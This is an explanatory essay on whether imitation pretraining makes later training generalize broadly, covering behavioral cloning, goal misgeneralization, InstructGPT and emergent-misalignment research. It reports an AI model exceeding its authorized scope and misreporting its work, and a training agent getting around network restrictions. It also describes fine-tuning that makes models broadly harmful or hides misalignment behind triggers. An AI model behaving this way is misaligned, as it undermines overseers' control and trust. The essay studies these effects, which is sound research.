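# Imitation pretraining as a bridge between agents trained from scratch and language models

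## How agents learn from imitation and from reward, and what is being asked

Imitation pretraining is a way of building an artificial agent in two stages. First, a neural network learns to predict what people did in recordings of a task, such as which keys a player pressed or how an operator moved a robot arm. Engineers then train the same network further, usually by letting it act and scoring the results. Large language models are built in much the same way. Their developers train a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, then use a small fraction of that effort to turn it into an assistant.

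In language models, the short second stage of training changes behavior surprisingly far beyond the examples it uses. A model trained to follow instructions almost entirely in English also follows them in French, and one trained to write insecure code may start giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code. Agents that learn from reward alone can behave very differently. Some play well under their training conditions but, when one detail of the game changes, navigate competently to the wrong place.

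Agents trained first by imitation and then by reward fall between agents trained from scratch and language models. They go through the same order of training as language models, but some have little else in common with them and have never processed any text. This makes them a useful test of whether copying a large and varied record of behavior is enough to make later training generalize broadly. The reward stage may also erase part of what the agents learned from imitation, since networks that learn something new often lose older abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

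### Copying and reward, with one tree as the example

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In modern agents, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. For example, an agent in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials from a blocky three-dimensional landscape, might be facing a tree with the task of getting a log. Twenty times a second, the policy receives the current image and earlier ones, and outputs probabilities for the keys and mouse movements.

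Behavioral cloning trains such a policy by supervised learning on demonstrations. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

where $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are the observations up to frame $t$, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at that frame, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable weights $\theta$. If the player in the recording held the attack button and the policy gave that action a probability of one half, the frame adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.99 it adds 0.01. Training moves the weights so that the sum falls, which means that the policy puts more and more probability on what people did. It may look only at the present and the past, because that is all it will have when it plays.

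The imitation prior is the policy's distribution over actions after cloning and before any training on reward. It contains whatever was in the recordings, including detours and bad habits. If many people made the recordings, the prior is a mixture of their ways of playing.

Reinforcement learning works without a demonstrator. The policy acts, the environment returns a number, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded a high number more probable. For the tree, the number could be 1 when a log lands in the inventory and 0 otherwise. The first 1 is hard to get. According to Baker and colleagues, a log takes sixty consecutive attack actions, so a policy that pressed the button at random on each frame would succeed on a given attempt with probability $1/2^{60}$. At twenty frames a second, one log would take more than three billion years of play on average. Until then, every episode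 returns 0 and the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

Cloning raises these odds even when the clone is mediocre. A policy that holds the button with probability 0.9 on each frame completes the run of sixty frames about once in 550 attempts, and one with probability 0.99 completes it more than half the time. Reward training can then find these successes and reinforce them. The reward depends only on getting the log, so a sequence of inputs that no human would use is rewarded as much as the demonstrators' methods.

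Post-training is any training after the large first stage. It can be supervised fine-tuning, which is further imitation on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as recordings of players who chop trees cleanly. It can also use people's preferences between two attempts, or reward. When it uses reward, engineers often add a KL penalty, a term that penalizes the policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of a reference policy, usually the clone. Suppose the clone has a one in a hundred chance of jumping when it faces the tree, and reward training has raised that to one in two. The penalty for each jump is then the logarithm of the ratio, about 3.9, times a weight the engineers choose. A large weight keeps the policy close to how people play while it improves at chopping. If the weight is zero, only the reward guides the policy.

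### Three families of agents

From-scratch agents start with random weights and learn by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. They learn everything they do from the tasks and rewards their designers give them.

A second family of agents learns by imitating gameplay, without language, mostly in Minecraft and console games. These agents take images as input and output button presses. The best known is Baker and colleagues' Minecraft model, which was trained on about 70,000 hours of online video.

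The third family consists of agents built by adding imitation to a language model. It includes most current vision-language-action models (VLAs), a type of robot policy. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that takes images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates control commands. The paper describes RT-2, from Google DeepMind, as the field's turning point. RT-2's developers started with a vision-language model pretrained on internet data, then trained it jointly on web tasks and robot demonstrations. This design became standard. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, contains the language model Llama 2.

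This complicates the question of breadth. Suppose a robot learns from a few hundred demonstrations to hand over knives handle first, and then turns scissors around too. That behavior may have come from copying the demonstrations or from the underlying language model, whose training text contained many remarks about sharp objects. Nobody can tell which by looking at the finished robot. The contribution of language training varies across designs (RT-1, the predecessor of RT-2, took only sentence features from a separate encoder), but it is rarely zero, since a VLA by definition has to process an instruction.

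Only agents trained to imitate play without language can be used to separate the effects of imitation from those of language, and they do so imperfectly because they also differ from language models in size and variety of data. Baker and colleagues' model has half a billion parameters, while GPT-3, the 2020 language model that much early post-training work built on, has 175 billion. Its training data also covers a single game, which is far less varied than the written record. If the effects of post-training spread broadly in such an agent, that would show that language isn't necessary for broad spread. A failure to spread would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the lack of language, the model's smaller size or its less varied data.

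### Skill and conduct

"Generalization" can refer to skill or to conduct, and in practice an agent can have one without the other. Generalization of skill is the ability to do a task in conditions that training did not include, as when an agent that learned to chop oaks by day also manages a birch at night. An agent generalizes in conduct when it carries a trained preference, style or restraint into new situations. For example, if the same agent had learned to leave trees next to villagers' houses alone, it might also leave their fences and crops alone. If it generalized very well in skill but very badly in conduct, it could destroy the crops, and its skill would make it efficient at doing so.

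The distinction comes from work on agents trained from scratch. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. It can stop doing anything sensible, or it can keep its abilities but pursue the wrong goal. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization, a term they adopted from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Conduct is broader than a goal because it also includes manner and restraint, but the distinction is the same.

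Their main demonstration used CoinRun, a platform game with levels generated by a program. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. In a further test they made the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it, which suggests it had learned something closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall".

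The same result appeared in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A third was trained in levels where keys were scarce and earned reward only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them, even those it didn't need.

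Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally. They compare how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary fixed policies. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent gets low reward on a path that is more probable under the goal-directed mixture. The measure classified the cases correctly in a small gridworld. For a policy that went to the old location of its goal, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the goal-directed mixture and 30 under the other (lower means more probable). For a policy that merely got stuck, the values were 72 and 69. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. In practice, researchers judge from behavior whether an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

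The CoinRun failure can't be attributed simply to the lack of an imitation prior. The training levels varied enormously in layout, but the coin was always at the end. A policy cloned from people playing those levels would face the same ambiguity, since every recording would show a person running right. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt at a remedy, used 100,000 levels and 200 million steps of play, and its standard agent still misgeneralized. Fairly modest changes to the data do reduce the failure. In Langosco and colleagues' runs, placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved generalization. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins placed anywhere.

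XLand, a simulated 3D world from DeepMind, made it clearer how far variety alone can take an agent trained from scratch. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used programs to generate landscapes, objects, opponents and goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, and the agent receives it as part of its input. The training process kept changing which tasks the agent saw, dropping those that had become too easy or were still too hard. After five generations of agents, the final one earned some reward on 95 percent of the test tasks held out of training, including every one that a human could solve. Its median score was 112 percent of a reference level computed with a fixed set of other policies. It also coped with hide and seek and capture the flag, which were not among its training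 games.

So broad skill does not require human demonstrations, though the agents still relied on some imitation, because each new generation began by copying the best agent of the previous one. Broad skill was also hard to achieve. Reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks did not succeed, and when the team removed both the adaptive choice of tasks and a special exploration objective, early agents learned nothing meaningful. Once trained, the general agent served as a base for further training, much as a pretrained model does. About half an hour of training on a new task could drastically improve its performance, even where training from scratch often failed completely.

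XLand provides less evidence about conduct. Since the agent reads its goal from the input, success on a new goal shows skill at carrying out many instructions. The closest evidence about conduct comes from two games in which Stooke and colleagues set thirteen snapshots of the final agent, from early to late in training, against one another. In one, a player could use either of two equally convenient spheres, but one choice interfered with the other player. Later snapshots avoided the conflict more often, although this brought no higher return on average. In the other, a version of the game of chicken, cooperation between identical copies rose with training, while agents tended to dominate weaker, earlier versions of themselves. These tendencies were by-products of training. Testing conduct would require training a restraint in one setting and then looking for it in another, which nobody did.

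### What spreads in language models

The classic case on the language side is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it from GPT-3 in three steps, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. First, about forty contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these by supervised learning (about 13,000 prompts). Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings (33,000 prompts). Finally, the researchers trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning to score higher on the reward model (31,000 prompts), with a KL penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word) for diverging from the fine-tuned model they started with. In the vocabulary of agents, GPT-3 is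 the clone, the text so far is the observation, and the next token is the action.

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, while the supervised step took 4.9 and the reinforcement learning took 60. Even so, labelers preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

Over 96 percent of the training data was in English, and very little of it was code. Yet the model followed instructions in French and answered questions about programs far more readily than GPT-3. This result led people to speak of a general notion of following instructions, but the published evidence for it was thin. Ouyang and colleagues showed examples, using prompts they had picked to illustrate the effect, but did not measure it. They also noted that the model often replied in English to requests in another language.

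GPT-3 could already write French and discuss code if the user phrased the prompt carefully, so the skill came from pretraining. Post-training added a disposition to do what the user asks, which generalized to areas where nobody had trained it. But the post-trained model tended to accept false premises in a question, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to the scarcity of such questions in training. Harmlessness also failed to generalize. The model produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did.

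Some evidence suggests that the breadth came from the post-training data rather than the pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the same GPT-3 on two public collections of academic language tasks with instructions attached, using about a million examples from each. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78 and 79 percent of the time, and even the supervised model, trained on only 13,000 prompts and without reward, did slightly better than them. The comparison favors InstructGPT somewhat, because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts. Still, it shows that the same prior can yield broader or narrower results depending on the post-training. In an interview written up by Scale AI (2022), Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, said he suspected that the generalization came from the diversity of customers' uses. His guess resembles the lesson of CoinRun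 and XLand.

Reward training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty did not fully reverse the drop and reduced the reward considerably. Mixing some of the original pretraining text back into the updates worked better, though scores on some tests did not fully recover.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) showed a more striking kind of spread. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a paper on another subject that summarizes the experiment, reports that the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20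 percent. The fine-tuning data covered only one narrow task, so the breadth of the change must have come from something already in the model.

Later experiments reproduced the effect with other models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its misaligned rate from 0.0 to 40.7 and lowered its mean alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect holds across model families and sizes, even when fine-tuning adjusts only a rank-1 adapter, a minimal add-on to the network. The survey adds that the effect also arises in base models, which have had pretraining but no assistant training. This finding is the most suggestive one for agents because base models are trained only by imitation.

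Two studies from 2026 trace the spread of misalignment back to the prior more directly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activations on the evaluation questions before any narrow fine-tuning. The misalignment that followed was broad but uneven across questions, and the earlier activations partly predicted how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in the model's activations that it associates with a persona. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent of judged answers to zero, and injecting them into the untouched model produced broad misalignment without any fine-tuning. The study also checked that the removal had not simply damaged the model's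 assistant behavior in general. Answers became more coherent, and a version of the intervention that left the assistant direction alone worked equally well.

If that account is right, it suggests why imitation might matter. Text comes from many kinds of writers, and a network that predicts text well needs some internal variable for the kind of writer it is continuing. Fine-tuning on insecure code could then shift that variable and everything that depends on it. Recordings of play also come from many kinds of people, some careful, some reckless, and some malicious toward other players. A cloned agent might hold a similar variable for the kind of player it is copying. A little post-training on careful mining could then make it careful with animals and neighbors. Or the variable might exist in language models only because writing makes character and motive explicit, which mouse movements mostly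 don't. Work on language models alone can't decide between these possibilities.

The emergent-misalignment findings are open to dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow fine-tuning can induce misalignment but finds the result highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its clearest case, a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this quick recovery largely disappeared when the researchers equalized response lengths, which had differed between the two datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the measured amount of misalignment shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. Skill and conduct are thus confused here as they are in robotics, even though this field has far better measurement tools.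 *Conditional misalignment* (2026), from members of the original group, warns that common interventions can hide the problem behind contextual triggers, so that a model looks cured in ordinary tests. On balance, this evidence indicates that misalignment does spread from narrow fine-tuning, but the size of the effect measured in any one experiment is less reliable.

### A premise that is itself contested

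Comparing agents with language models assumes that post-training makes language models' behavior both broad and dependable. The findings above support "broad" much better than "dependable". For example, in September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the decision followed internal tests. The model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

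Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same tests found the model better than the previous version at complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, meaning stopping before the work is complete. But it was also more likely to use outside tools and services when doing so could be unsafe. The press accounts give no failure rates and rest largely on one newspaper's reporting, although OpenAI has confirmed that it abandoned the release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model was involved in the 20 September incident, in which an OpenAI agent in training got around its network restrictions.

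What went wrong has at least two possible explanations. The restraint that OpenAI trained into the model may not have generalized from the situations used in training to the longer, less supervised tasks that the new version could take on. Or training for persistence may have generalized too widely, as narrow training often does in these models, and overridden the restraint. Jain's remark that there is a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope fits the second explanation a little better, but OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause when it announced the decision.

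The same ambiguity will arise for game and robot agents, and most of their standard measures cannot resolve it. Counts of logs gathered, levels finished or objects placed measure skill, and GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have looked like progress by such counts.

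## What theory predicts when reward training starts from a cloned policy

Whether restraint learned in one setting carries over to another depends partly on how reward training changes the policy it starts from. When that policy is a clone and the training includes a KL penalty, a short derivation gives the exact end point. The derivation explains why cloning makes rewarded behavior easier to find, but not why a little post-training would change conduct in situations it didn't cover. There are several rival hypotheses about that.

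### Reward training as reweighting

Let $x$ be a complete behavior, such as one episode of play, and $r(x)$ its reward. Write $\pi_0$ for the clone and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The divergence term is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the new policy's own behavior. Now multiply each of the clone's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

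$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\beta\log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

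Suppose a clone does A in 60 percent of episodes, B in 39 percent and C in 1 percent, and only C earns a reward, which is 1. At $\beta=0.25$ the formula multiplies C's share by $e^4$, about 55, and C rises to about 36 percent after rescaling. At $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is about 22,000 and C rises to over 99 percent. A and B keep their ratio of 60 to 39 because they earn the same reward. A fourth behavior that the clone never produced would stay at zero whatever its reward, because the formula only multiplies existing shares.

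Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as an update of beliefs. The clone is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the trained policy approximates the posterior. Their paper is about language models, but *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the same result for the whole trajectory of an agent that acts over many steps. Agents control their actions but not how the world responds, so in a game with random events, training can't make lucky episodes more common, and the policy may only get close to $\pi^*$.

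Very small probabilities matter more for exploration than the zero in the example. A neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the agent has to try a behavior before the learning algorithm can reward it. If the clone does something once in a million episodes, the optimum at $\beta=0.05$ gives that behavior more than 99 percent of the probability. But a training run of 10,000 episodes has only about a one percent chance of including it. Cloning therefore largely determines which rewarded behaviors the second stage can discover. It also takes the agent to the places good players reach, without the agent having to search for them.

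Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever gets the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that exactly matched what people want. In language models, it makes the text repetitive and less fluent. A game agent might settle on a single route through each level. That is fine if the route is all anyone wants, but the agent would lose the variety that made the clone a useful starting point for other tasks.

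These results describe the policy that training reaches if it converges. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also limits how far the policy moves in each update. So an agent trained briefly without a penalty may still resemble the cloned policy it started from. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why, in language-model training, reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The theory also doesn't account for networks losing skills in states that reward training seldom visits.

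Under the formula, the optimal policy differs from the clone only where there is reward to gain. If the reward training consists only of episodes at trees, every behavior in a village counts equally, and the optimum there is the clone's own distribution. An agent that reached this optimum exactly would chop better and treat fences and crops just as before. Broad changes like emergent misalignment must therefore come from the way networks generalize, because the objective doesn't reward them.

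### A mixture of demonstrators

One hypothesis is that a clone of many people keeps track of which kind of player it is copying. An ideal clone would then have the form

$$\pi_0(a\mid h)=\sum_k P(k\mid h)\,\pi_k(a\mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history of the episode so far, $\pi_k$ is how players of kind $k$ behave, and $P(k\mid h)$ is the probability that this player is of kind $k$. According to the hypothesis, post-training mostly changes the weights on the kinds and leaves each kind's behavior alone. Since the same weights affect every situation, conduct changes everywhere.

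A little evidence can shift the weights a long way. Suppose careful players supplied 10 percent of the recordings, and engineers post-train the clone on four examples, each three times likelier to come from a careful player than from anyone else. Refilling a hole after digging would be such an example if careful players did it 60 percent of the time and others 20 percent. The odds on "careful" start at 1 to 9, and each example triples them:

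$$\frac{1}{9}\times 3^4=9$$

Odds of 9 to 1 give careful players 90 percent of the weight. This also changes what the agent does beside a field, which none of the examples contained. If careful players walk around crops 95 percent of the time and others 40 percent, the clone originally walked around them about 46 percent of the time. With the new weights, it does so about 90 percent of the time.

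The calculation assumes that the examples are independent once the kind of player is known. Four clips of the same habit would be weaker evidence of general carefulness than clips of four different habits, which fits Long Ouyang's guess that InstructGPT generalized because its customers' uses were so diverse. Training also isn't exact Bayesian updating. One pass over four examples may hardly change a network, while a thousand passes may change it a great deal without adding any evidence.

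The hypothesis requires that traits be consistent across situations in the data. If players who refill holes walk around crops 40 percent of the time, and so does everyone else, shifting weight between the two kinds of player won't change how often the clone tramples crops. The hypothesis also requires that the network represent the kinds of player. A clone with a short memory, or one trained on clips too brief to reveal a player's character, might predict each action from the current scene without needing to represent the kind of player.

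In a toy experiment, Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed that a network can learn to distinguish types of author without labels. He imagined an encyclopedia in which each article was written by one of three types of author. Type A authors believed one set of propositions, type B authors believed a different set, and the third type believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each. A linear classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average for type A, it produced type A propositions 89 percent of the time.

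The experiment satisfies both conditions by design, since each author's beliefs hold throughout an article. Andreas also set the internal state by hand, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning would find the same variable. But the network was small and had learned nothing about human character, which suggests that the basic mechanism doesn't need a large model or data as rich as real language. It could also arise from training on sequences of button presses if players differ consistently.

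Andreas also collected examples from real text. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted whether a review was positive with 92 percent accuracy, although the network had never seen the star ratings. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. Lin and colleagues used questions that people often answer wrongly online. A prompt presenting the answers as those of a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20 percent. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so they changed something more general than knowledge of the answers.

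Andreas cautioned that hidden variables are hard to learn without labels, and that networks often learn the wrong ones. He suggested that labeling even a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. Game recordings are easier in one respect, because an account name can link many sessions by the same player.

### Anthropic's account of persona selection

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to AI assistants, crediting Andreas among others. They work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. On their account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would respond that way. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such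 code makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

Their best evidence comes from inoculation prompting, in which researchers train on the same insecure code but change the request to ask for it explicitly. The broad misalignment then disappears. The mixture model easily explains this because helpful and malicious characters are about equally likely to write insecure code when the user asks for it, so each example leaves the odds between the two roughly unchanged. A similar experiment in a game would train an agent on clips of players demolishing a house, with the owner's request to demolish it visible in half of the experiments.

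Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Researchers had found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other work found that the same internal directions for traits such as sycophancy mediate changes caused by prompts and by training. One would expect this if fine-tuning makes permanent an inference the model could already draw from its context.

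Still, Marks and colleagues consider it too strong to say that fine-tuning is just conditioning. In one experiment, a user wrote that a coin toss would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants, the pretrained model it was built from typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's turn. The Assistant's traits may be leaking into other characters, or the model may have preferences that belong to no character. Researchers have also found some internal features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up under 1 percent of the total.

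Marks and colleagues treat agents trained from scratch as a clear exception. Networks that learned chess and Go by self-play had no demonstrators to copy, so whatever drives their goal-directed behavior can't be a learned character. They expect post-training to reuse characters if a humanlike character could plausibly behave in the way the training rewards, because reuse is then a simple way to fit the data. Helpful chat meets that condition, but reward training in a game may not, because an exploit that no player ever performed may score highest.

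### Other ways to explain breadth

Another possibility is that breadth depends on language specifically. Text has words for character, so a language model can learn to associate carelessness with tools and carelessness with animals even if no one person in its data shows both. Text can also change a model's behavior without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its fine-tuning had included no examples of this. An agent trained only on images and button presses has no text from which to learn in either of these ways.

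The effect of scale is harder to separate from the other factors, because larger networks can represent finer differences between people but usually also get more varied data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found emergent misalignment across model sizes, which suggests that the model size threshold isn't high, at least among language models. It is still unknown whether a game agent with half a billion parameters is above whatever threshold exists.

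The strongest rival, in my reading of the evidence as it stands, would be one that needs no demonstrators at all.

Narrow behavior may be harder to learn than general behavior. A network that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn both the bad advice and when to give it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow version, but that the general solution is measurably more stable and efficient. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an update on the same research, describes models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere, which the researchers trained by adding a KL penalty that preserved behavior in other domains. The reweighting formula predicts this result, since a penalty on changes outside medicine leaves no reason to change behavior there.

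Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task to look for narrow solutions, which would fit the data equally well without the broad misalignment. They found no strong examples. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's activations in similar directions on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts.

These results also fit the mixture hypothesis. If a network already has a variable for the kind of author it is imitating, adjusting that variable is an easy general solution. The two explanations differ for an agent trained from scratch, without demonstrators. It would have no author variable to adjust, but changing its behavior everywhere could still be easier than learning an exception.

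The internal evidence for either explanation is less settled than these studies suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. After equalizing response lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign their models repeatedly. Movable weights would allow this, since four careless examples can undo four careful ones, but so would many other mechanisms.

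### How errors compound in a clone

These mechanisms help only if the clone can keep playing sensibly. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows why this is difficult. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test inputs resemble training inputs, but a policy's actions determine its next inputs. After one mistake, the clone may be in a situation that no demonstrator reached, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

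Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations the demonstrator visits, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. The chance that it makes at least one error is at most $T\epsilon$. If it never recovers, an error can lead to up to $T$ bad steps, so the expected number of extra bad steps can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and an episode of 1,000 steps, or fifty seconds of Minecraft, the bound is 100 bad steps. Doubling the episode length quadruples the bound to 400.

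Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some tasks are this bad. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the clone act, asks the expert what the clone should have done in the situations it reached, and adds the answers to the training data. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with only a small, fixed loss in performance, the clone's total shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to $T$. Reward training also takes place in situations the policy itself reaches, so it can correct drift that more copying of the same recordings would leave in place.

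Even plain cloning can avoid the quadratic growth, which comes from holding the error per step fixed as episodes get longer, although longer recordings also contain more data. Consider a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a million candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. A candidate that would depart from the demonstrator in a fraction $p$ of episodes matches all of $n$ recorded episodes with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With 1,000 recordings, one can be 95 percent confident that any candidate matching all of them departs in at most about 1.7 percent of new episodes. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, the clone therefore loses at most about 0.017 on average, regardless of episode length.

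That argument requires that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's and that the new episodes resemble the recorded ones. An out-of-distribution test deliberately violates the second requirement. A clone of many players may have another problem in such a test, because once it blunders, its history looks like a poor player's, and an accurate predictor would keep playing like one.

### Where the explanations disagree

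Suppose researchers train an agent to be careful in one situation and then test it in others. The explanations differ on how far the carefulness should spread, depending on how the agent learned to play.

| Explanation | Clone of many players, no language | Clone of one consistent player, no language | Agent trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of demonstrators | Broad, if traits are consistent | Narrow | Narrow |
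| Language representations | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Scale | Broad only in a large network | Broad only in a large network | Broad only in a large network |
| General solutions are easier | Broad | Broad | Broad |

Scripted players would allow a cleaner test than human recordings. In one dataset, half the players would be careful both when mining and around crops, and the other half careless in both. In a second, each habit would be just as common but assigned independently of the other. Researchers would clone both datasets with the same network, then fine-tune both clones to mine carefully. If the mixture hypothesis is right, only the first clone should become more careful around crops. Both might if general solutions are simply easier to learn, and neither should if generalizing from mining to crops requires language.

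Reward training could also change behavior in unintended ways. Suppose the reward is 1 for getting a log within a minute, which careful players do half the time and careless players do 80 percent of the time. If a clone starts with 10 percent careful players in its mixture, applying the reweighting formula at $\beta=0.25$ reduces their share to under 7 percent. If that change in weights carried over to other situations, the agent would trample more crops, even though the reward training included no crops and no penalty for being careful.

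## Minecraft agents pretrained on video

The tree-chopping agent in these examples has a real counterpart, a Minecraft agent that OpenAI trained in 2022, first by behavioral cloning and then by reinforcement learning. OpenAI called its method Video PreTraining (VPT). Players had by then posted hundreds of thousands of hours of Minecraft video online, but the videos show only the screen, and behavioral cloning also requires a record of the keys the player pressed.

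### Working out which keys the players pressed

Baker and colleagues inferred the missing actions with a separate network, an inverse dynamics model. They paid contractors $20 an hour to play, recorded the video and inputs, and trained the model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The model takes 128 consecutive frames, about six seconds of play, and estimates the action at each one.

Inferring actions from video is much easier than cloning because the inverse dynamics model also has the frames that come after each action. It estimates $p(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$, where $T$ is the last frame of the clip, while a policy has only the frames up to $t$. The inverse dynamics model has to learn the rules of the game, which are simple compared with the variety of things people do in it. If the inventory window opens in the next frame, the model only needs to have learned that the E key opens the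 inventory. At the same moment, a policy has to predict whether this player is about to craft something or carry on chopping, and either might be reasonable.

On contractor gameplay held out of training, the model predicted 90.6 percent of keypresses correctly and explained 97 percent of the variance in mouse movement. It needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy. The model loses this advantage at the end of a clip, where there are no later frames, so the researchers moved the model's window along 64 frames at a time and kept only the labels from its middle half.

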